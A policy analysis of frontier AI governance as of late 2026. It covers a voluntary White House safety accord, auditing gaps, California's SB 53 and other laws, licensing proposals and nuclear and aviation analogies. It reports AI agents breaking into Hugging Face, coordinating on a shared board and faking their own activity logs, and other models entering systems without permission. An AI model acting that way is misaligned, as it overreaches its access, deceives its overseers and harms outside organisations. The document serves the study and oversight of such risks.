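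*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, though both train their own models and supply computing power to companies that signed.

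### The four layers

Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
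2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model tries to reach the internet during a test. Monitoring software should block the attempt and alert a person. The internal team checks that the software was on and that someone dealt with the alert. The auditor might examine a sample of these alerts, and the directors should hear about anything the managers haven't fixed.

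The companies had good reason to mention hacking. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. Under the accord, those employees could have taken their concerns to an internal team that, unlike Boeing's internal safety review board, reported to directors.

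The second layer, internal audit, may be the biggest change for some developers, since most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored received zero for it. The fourth, a board safety committee, adds less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have one. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes, so he can replace any director, including the members of a formally independent committee.

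The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. For now there is no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

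| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors therefore arrive a month before the companies must have any standards for them to audit against. A company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be checking its own work. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit.

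Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. From 2017 to 2020 he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies and oversees their auditors, so he knows the system that the accord resembles.

### What makes a financial audit worth something

Investors can't inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on an auditor whom the company pays. For a long time this arrangement often worked badly. It works better now because of several protections, many of which governments added after scandals.

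Auditors need a written standard. When they check a large American company's financial controls, such as whether one employee can both approve a payment and send it, they use a published framework that the company did not write. But under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company whose policy is to review one in every thousand suspicious alerts could get a clean report by following that policy.

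The government has talked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others about a framework for evaluating AI models. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government decided in August not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Auditors can't publicly certify that a company meets the framework if the public can't read it.

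Auditors must also be free of conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts, which turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also puts independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. As *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out, the accord requires an "independent" auditor but does not define the word. An AI company could therefore hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them.

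Liability for false statements gives auditors and executives a personal reason to be careful. If audited accounts in a share offering are materially wrong, investors can sue the auditor, which must show that it investigated properly. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. The accord creates no liability of this kind, and an AI auditor would normally owe its duties only to the company that hired it.

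Companies could still face action under other laws for lying about their compliance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* made this point about an earlier set of voluntary AI promises in 2023. For example, the FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it fined the company $5 billion for violating the settlement that followed. But Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

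Finally, somebody has to inspect the auditors. Accounting firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron went bankrupt. Nuclear companies also inspect one another, but they have a regulator that can shut a plant. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced most of the accountants' peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest firms every year. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits it examined. It deliberately picks risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but 46 percent is still a poor result for a profession with detailed standards and heavy liability.

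Inspection seems to help. The economists Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The accord does not set up an inspector of this kind.

The SEC generally won't accept financial accounts that the auditor says are wrong, and a company that can't file proper accounts may lose its stock exchange listing. Under the accord, an AI company must fix the problems an auditor finds, but it can keep training or selling the model in the meantime. None of the four layers requires it to publish the auditor's report.

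### The case for the accord

The accord's defenders can point out that it is already in place, while Congress is deadlocked over federal legislation. Even after Enron made the need for action obvious, Congress took eight months to pass Sarbanes-Oxley, and the audits of financial controls it required started more than two years after that. AI companies are due to hire their auditors 93 days after signing the accord. If dangerous capabilities are arriving quickly, a weak check this winter could be more useful than a strong one in 2029.

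The accord covers training as well as release. Kierans and colleagues worry that an AI model could be stolen or escape before anyone outside the company has seen it. An auditor who checks the controls on training might notice that they are too weak.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open. His employer, the Cato Institute, generally favours lighter regulation. Trump's defence is weaker, because he said the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to examine them, which would also be an argument against the external auditors.

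Companies may still keep to a voluntary pact if the government has other ways to hurt them. According to Fortune, the administration effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available. A signatory that ignored the accord might fear similar treatment. But export controls are a crude way to enforce a promise, because a company can't know in advance what would trigger them.

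The accord could also make the directors' duty of oversight more useful to shareholders. A critical report from an auditor to a board committee would be a formal record of the kind that Delaware still lets shareholders inspect, and it would help them show that the board had been warned. Directors would find such a report harder to ignore, though managers might respond by keeping the auditor away from the most awkward questions.

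### An independent standard-setter

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor who has studied accounting standards, thinks private governance can work if somebody independent writes the rules. He made the argument in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), twelve days before the companies signed the accord. He argues that a new AI agency would answer to the White House because the Supreme Court's June decision in Trump v. Slaughter left the Federal Reserve as the only federal agency that doesn't.

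Gadinis would build instead on what companies already do. Google DeepMind consulted more than thirty outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft has an office that enforces its AI rules, and the company has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019. In one, it refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. He thinks that governments tend to copy such arrangements, and that the EU's AI Act adopted the companies' system "almost intact".

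That claim is too strong, since much of the Act follows older European product safety laws, with their conformity checks and CE marks. It is more accurate for the Act's rules on the most advanced models, because those rules resemble the companies' own safety frameworks.

Gadinis's main point is that companies can't make their own governance credible, because nobody independent checks that they follow it. This point doesn't depend on the history of the Act. He wants a written standard and auditors who verify that each company has met it.

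His model is international accounting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international rules, and the profession ran it for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001, the board that writes the rules became independent of the industry. Its members now work full-time, have given up their ties to firms, and are paid by a foundation they do not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions require the use of the board's rules.

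This design would limit a president's influence better than an ordinary agency would, because officials could block a member but not rewrite a rule. But the accountants' club reformed because the SEC controlled access to the world's largest capital market. The AI companies' regular meetings could easily become a similar club, and no regulator has yet told the companies that it will reject their standards unless they give up control.

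AI is also harder to audit than accounts. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds, but researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is aligned. An early standard would therefore have to focus on procedures, such as how long a company tests a model and who sees the results. Procedures are worth checking, but the Kemeny commission found that the nuclear industry had come to believe that following the rules was enough to make it safe.

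### Wheeler and the would-be auditors

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. He wrote the piece for the Brookings Institution, a think tank that receives money from Google, Amazon and Meta. His criticism is a fair reading of the accord's text, which lets the companies choose their controls, their auditors and, for now, their standards.

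AI executives proposed a common standard-setting framework to G7 leaders this summer. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler supported the idea on the conditions that governments and civil society take part and that the results be enforceable. The accord's standards meetings include only the companies, and it has no means of enforcement.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Auditors do little about that race, because a clean audit of a company's controls gives the company no reason to slow down.

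Some of the most specific criticism comes from people who want to do the audits. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties, and have their work independently reviewed. She also warns that a company could hire an assessor for a narrow job and let customers mistake the result for a general endorsement. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones.

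Both would gain from such rules, which could create demand for established audit firms and exclude cheaper rivals. Qualifications designed around audit firms might shut out specialists such as METR, which tested unreleased models at four AI companies this spring and may know more about them than any accountant. Desai accepts that neither auditing nor technical expertise is enough alone. The gaps she describes are real regardless of who profits from filling them, and readers can confirm them in the text of the accord.

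Desai sees promise in a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Even quarterly tests may be too infrequent for frontier developers. OpenAI's last two flagship models came out about two months apart, so a test could easily cover a model that the company had already replaced.

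## Laws and licensing proposals for frontier AI

The accord carries no penalties, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed binding laws on frontier AI. None of these laws requires a licence like those needed for a reactor or a new airliner design. A developer can train and release a powerful model without prior approval, as long as it meets certain duties, most of which concern what it publishes and whether it follows its own rules.

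### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework explaining how it sets its danger thresholds, protects its models' weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The law leaves the thresholds to the company, but requires it to follow whatever it has written and bans misleading statements about whether it has done so.

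The company can still rewrite its framework, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened theirs in 2025 without explaining why, which would now be illegal. However, a company is less likely to violate its framework if it commits to little, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in the framework.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property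 damage.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow enough that a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm.

Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company required to report only the assessments it makes may make fewer or less thorough ones.

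The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees get strong protection in court. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

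The rules protect disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. They might not have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI's complaint was about how he communicated with METR.

### An escape that nobody had to report

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of the incident rule. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

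Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. They thought it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived anyone, and that the higher risk would be even harder to show.

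The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in late August, after the hearing. They found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the deception much clearer. The state would still have had to decide whether the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. Requiring so much analysis before anyone files a report defeats much of the purpose of a reporting rule, since officials need the report to do the analysis.

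The public learned about the incident mainly because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it and OpenAI gave investigators access. OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A state investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such terms.

### Enforcement so far

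In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and Fortune reports that the company's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour for such models. The Midas Project found no sign of them. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and could revise it, replied that the wording required the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

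After the Hugging Face incident, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

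Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports a claim under public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that states have used against polluters and opioid manufacturers. The doctrine does not depend on SB 53's definitions, so Attorney General Bonta can pursue an incident that the new law did not require OpenAI to report.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

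New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That power could matter more than the deadline, because the office can respond to new problems without waiting for a new law. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Both New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws have the same gap as California's.

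An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was much closer to a licensing law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90 percent.

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer must reduce these risks even if its own framework doesn't require it to.

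Companies still have a lot of influence over what that duty means in practice. Most large developers follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, under which each defines its own levels of acceptable risk and justifies them to the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This last power is similar to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, but the AI Act has no equivalent of the FAA's approval of new designs.

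### Fines and revenue

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. The last column of the table shows how long it would need to take in an amount equal to the largest fine under each law.

| Law | Time to report an incident | Largest fine | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 8 or 24 minutes |
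| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

The maximum European fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion, though the actual limit is lower for now because the Act uses the previous year's turnover and the company is growing fast. California's maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The heater maker Vornado paid $7.5 million for failing to report fires promptly, while an AI developer could owe California at most $1 million for failing to report one catastrophe.

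A $1 million fine would hardly affect a company's decision whether to delay a profitable model, although fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that the company had lied about safety might cost it far more.

### The case for starting with disclosure

California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then wrote the weaker SB 53. An early version of SB 53 included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, criticizes SB 53 for leaving the state to rely on the press, tips and suspicion to catch violations.

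The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with mandatory transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, also describes SB 53 as a first step. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules, because legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait.

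That plan is reasonable if the evidence arrives, but the Hugging Face case suggests that the incident reports will miss much of what legislators most need to know. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California has also begun to organise outside checks. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The two laws address a weakness of the White House accord, which does not define an independent auditor. But GovBuddy's *SB 813* shows that the new law adds a separate chapter to California's code and leaves SB 53 unchanged, so SB 53 still doesn't require developers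 to hire a verifier.

### The 2023 case for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out the argument more carefully in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) identifies three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them. Developers can't reliably prevent a released model from causing harm. And once a model's weights are public or stolen, its abilities can spread quickly to people who could never have built it. All three are reasons to check a model before release, because correcting it afterwards may be impossible.

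The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards, a duty to give regulators information, and means of enforcement, the strongest of which was a licence. It said that licensing the models of that time could be excessive but might become justified if models began to pose severe risks to public safety. Models that break out of a test and attack another company are at least evidence that the case for licensing should be reconsidered.

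Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body in September 2023, but Congress never adopted it. President Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but did not require them to get permission before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

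### The Senate proposals of 2026

After the summer's incidents, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) began drafting a bill on frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms, which Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

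A power to block a model is weaker than a licensing requirement. A company that needs a licence can't proceed until it persuades the regulator. If the regulator only has a power to block, the company can proceed unless officials act in time and can defend their decision to a judge. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, NRC staff waited for proof of danger even though the licence put the burden of proof on the owner. Officials who bore that burden themselves would probably hesitate more.

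The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

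Another proposal would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before its release. That would give outsiders a right to test models, which METR and others now do by invitation. The 45 days would take up much of OpenAI's recent two-month release cycle, although the board could test a model while the company ran its own checks. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026.

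### Objections to licensing

Regulators know much less about frontier models than the companies do, and they compete with those companies for staff without being able to match their salaries. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence makes the company produce the evidence. The NRC can refuse a reactor application that leaves its questions unanswered, even though it does not design reactors itself. This works only if the agency can recognise a good answer, which is much harder for a model's alignment than for a reactor's cooling system. An AI regulator could start with things it can check, such as how well a company guards its weights and confines its models during tests. A licence of that kind might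 have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it would give little indication of whether a model was safe to release.

Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing one reactor application. Anthropic earns that much in less than three days, but the same expense would use up a full year's revenue at a company just large enough to count as a large developer under SB 53. Large companies that ask for regulation may therefore be hoping to keep smaller rivals out.

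Licensing would at first exempt small companies, as its supporters usually reply, because it would apply only to models too expensive for them to train. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a twenty-seventh of that in three years. The government would then have to lower the threshold and include smaller companies, or keep it and leave equally capable models unlicensed. California has at least planned for this problem, because its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

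An American licence would not bind Chinese developers, and anyone can download many of their models. Wiener himself told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle". If American companies waited months for approval, Chinese ones might catch up.

How strong this objection is depends on how long the review takes. Chinese developers are some months behind, so a 45-day review would probably use up only part of the American lead. A licence would also help with competition at home. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because careless rivals would continue, but a licence would bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX too. Foreign competition is therefore a better argument for fast licensing and international agreements than for no licensing at all.

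### An agency the president controls

Many people who favour licensing want an independent commission to run it, so that a president can't approve a friend's model or block a critic's. Congress used to make such commissions independent by letting the president dismiss their members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

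The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* would almost certainly allow the president to dismiss members of an AI licensing commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court regards writing binding rules for private companies, judging cases against them and suing them as executive power, which the president must be able to control by dismissing officials. A licensing body would need most of these powers. The Court upheld protection from dismissal for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, but it relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would not have.

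Chief Justice John Roberts gave a democratic argument for the ruling, writing that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Voters can punish a president who allows a dangerous model to be released, but they can't remove a commissioner. That accountability is less reassuring when the harm is irreversible, because the election may come too late.

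The Slaughter ruling weakens the case for an independent federal licensing commission more than the case for licensing itself. An ordinary department under the president could still issue licences, and courts could still review its decisions. State agencies, such as New York's new office, can also remain independent of the president, because the ruling rests on the part of the Constitution that gives him federal executive power. But the Senate draft would override state AI laws and give the power to block models to federal officials whom the president can dismiss. Together, the ruling and the draft would leave very few officials who could block a model that the president wanted released.

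Congress could still limit a president's influence through procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or more than a simple majority to approve it. On a commission divided between the parties, that could force the president's appointees to win over at least one opponent. The president could respond by dismissing the opponents, which might leave the commission unable to act.

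The effect of a commission with no members would depend on the kind of law Congress had passed. If developers needed a licence, the commission could not approve any new models, and the companies would press the president to fill the seats. If the commission only had the power to block models, every model would go ahead because nobody could block it.

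## Where frontier AI differs from reactors, aircraft and pathogens

People who want governments to license AI developers often cite reactors and aircraft as precedents, so it matters whether a method that works for one dangerous technology will work for another. Most research on this question has compared AI with nuclear technology.

### The nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language papers and reports that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. To be included, a work had to engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. Someone who rejects the comparison outright would rarely write such a work, so the review is a better guide to how scholars use the analogy than to how many find it convincing.

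Three of Hatz's four groups of works deal mainly with nuclear weapons and relations between states. They cover early attempts to control the bomb, strategies such as deterrence, and international bodies. Only the fourth is about safety regulation within a country, and Hatz calls it "quite optimistic". Some works in this group propose that AI developers show in advance that their risks stay below a set limit. Others propose that private auditors check a developer's security while a public body tests its models.

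Scholars agree that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology has several weak points. AI is software, so it is harder to detect and control than uranium, and it changes much faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at first. No event like the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it can be useful even where it fails. For instance, researchers who concluded that arms inspections would work badly for software turned to tracking the chips that AI needs.

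AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which matters most to people who think the nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer to compare AI with electricity. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, not its physics. But the two sides disagree about those consequences, so the comparison can't resolve their dispute. It is more useful to compare narrower properties that determine whether a governance tool can work, however large the danger turns out to be.

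### Seven properties

Frontier AI has something in common with each of the older technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the best overview of the AI side of the comparison. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) collects figures on AI incidents, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes what outside assessors can see.

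| Property | Reactors | Airliners | Pathogen laboratories | Frontier AI | Source on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts calculate the chance of failure? | Largely, for hazards they have identified | Largely, for hazards they have identified | Only roughly, and they disagree enormously | Not with any robust figure | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Do small failures warn of large ones? | Often | Often | Sometimes, if staff report them | Possibly, and there were 362 recorded incidents in 2025 | *The Watchtower Imperative* |
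| How often does the product change? | Rarely, over decades | Every few years | With each new experiment | From month to month | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| How many sites or makers are there? | About 95 American reactors | Two main makers, thousands of aircraft | About 230 registered American organisations, and unknown others | A few developers, whose models affect billions of people | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
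| Can an outsider inspect it? | Yes | Yes, though regulators rely on the maker's staff | Often not, if the money is private | Mostly only as far as the developer allows | Ziosi and colleagues |
| Can anyone recall a release? | Not the radiation | Yes, regulators can ground a fleet | Not once a pathogen spreads | Not if the developer has published the weights | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
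| Does one company's accident hurt its rivals? | Yes, it can close their plants | Less, since regulators can ground one model | Sometimes, through new rules for all | Unclear, though separate models may share weaknesses | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

Frontier AI has few developers, which should make it easier to supervise than pathogen laboratories. But when many businesses depend on one model, a fault in it affects them all, and so does withdrawing it. An airline that loses one type of aircraft can often fly another, while a hospital that has built its records system around a model may have no quick replacement. A regulator might therefore hesitate to withdraw a model even if it has the power to do so.

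Withdrawing a model because of a dangerous ability may not keep that ability out of public reach for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best models with private weights are less than a year ahead of the best ones that anyone can download, so a downloadable model may have the same ability within about a year.

Fear of a shared backlash led reactor owners to inspect one another's plants, but investors in AI show little sign of that fear. Anthropic raised a record sum in November 2026, months after its models and OpenAI's had broken into other organisations' systems. Developers still have a technical reason to warn one another about flaws. Separately built models seem to process information in similar ways, so a flaw found in one justifies testing the others.

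### Calculating the chance of failure

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can do this for frontier AI, because people use the same model for very different tasks in settings its developer doesn't control. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who found many open questions about how to build a risk model for AI.

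*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five older industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and finds that all of them combine estimates of overall risk with guarantees about particular events. For example, an airliner must be able to keep climbing if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is.

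Engineers can give that guarantee because they know how wings and engines work. AI developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than designing its inner workings piece by piece. Nobody can work out from those numbers how the model will behave in an untested situation. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose behaviour developers can prove.

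Some researchers are adapting the nuclear industry's methods in the meantime. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others that estimates the chance of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 20, 10 and 5 percent gives a chance of 1 in 1,000. If all three are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true chance is either about 1 in 37 or 1 in 27,000. Wisakanto and colleagues allow for this by using broad bands of likelihood instead of single figures. Bands can show which of two dangers deserves more attention, but they are too coarse to show that a risk is below a strict limit.

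### Who sets the limit?

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, think regulators should set such limits for AI anyway, as they do in aviation. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

Campos and colleagues propose turning a limit on risk into pairs of tests, one of a model's capabilities and one of its safeguards. Suppose society will accept at most a 10 percent chance per year that an AI model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Experts first estimate how well a model would have to perform on certain hacking tasks to push the risk above that level. They then work out how reliable the safeguards must be for a model that performs that well. A company can do most of this work before it trains the model, so less remains that could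 delay the release.

According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and some uses have no accident record like the one aviation regulators started from. A government could still choose a limit, since how much risk people will accept is a political question, but officials would have trouble telling whether a company had kept to it. For now, a numerical limit would be most useful for forcing companies to publish and defend their risk estimates.

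### Do safety cases transfer?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries adopted it, including aerospace and offshore energy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

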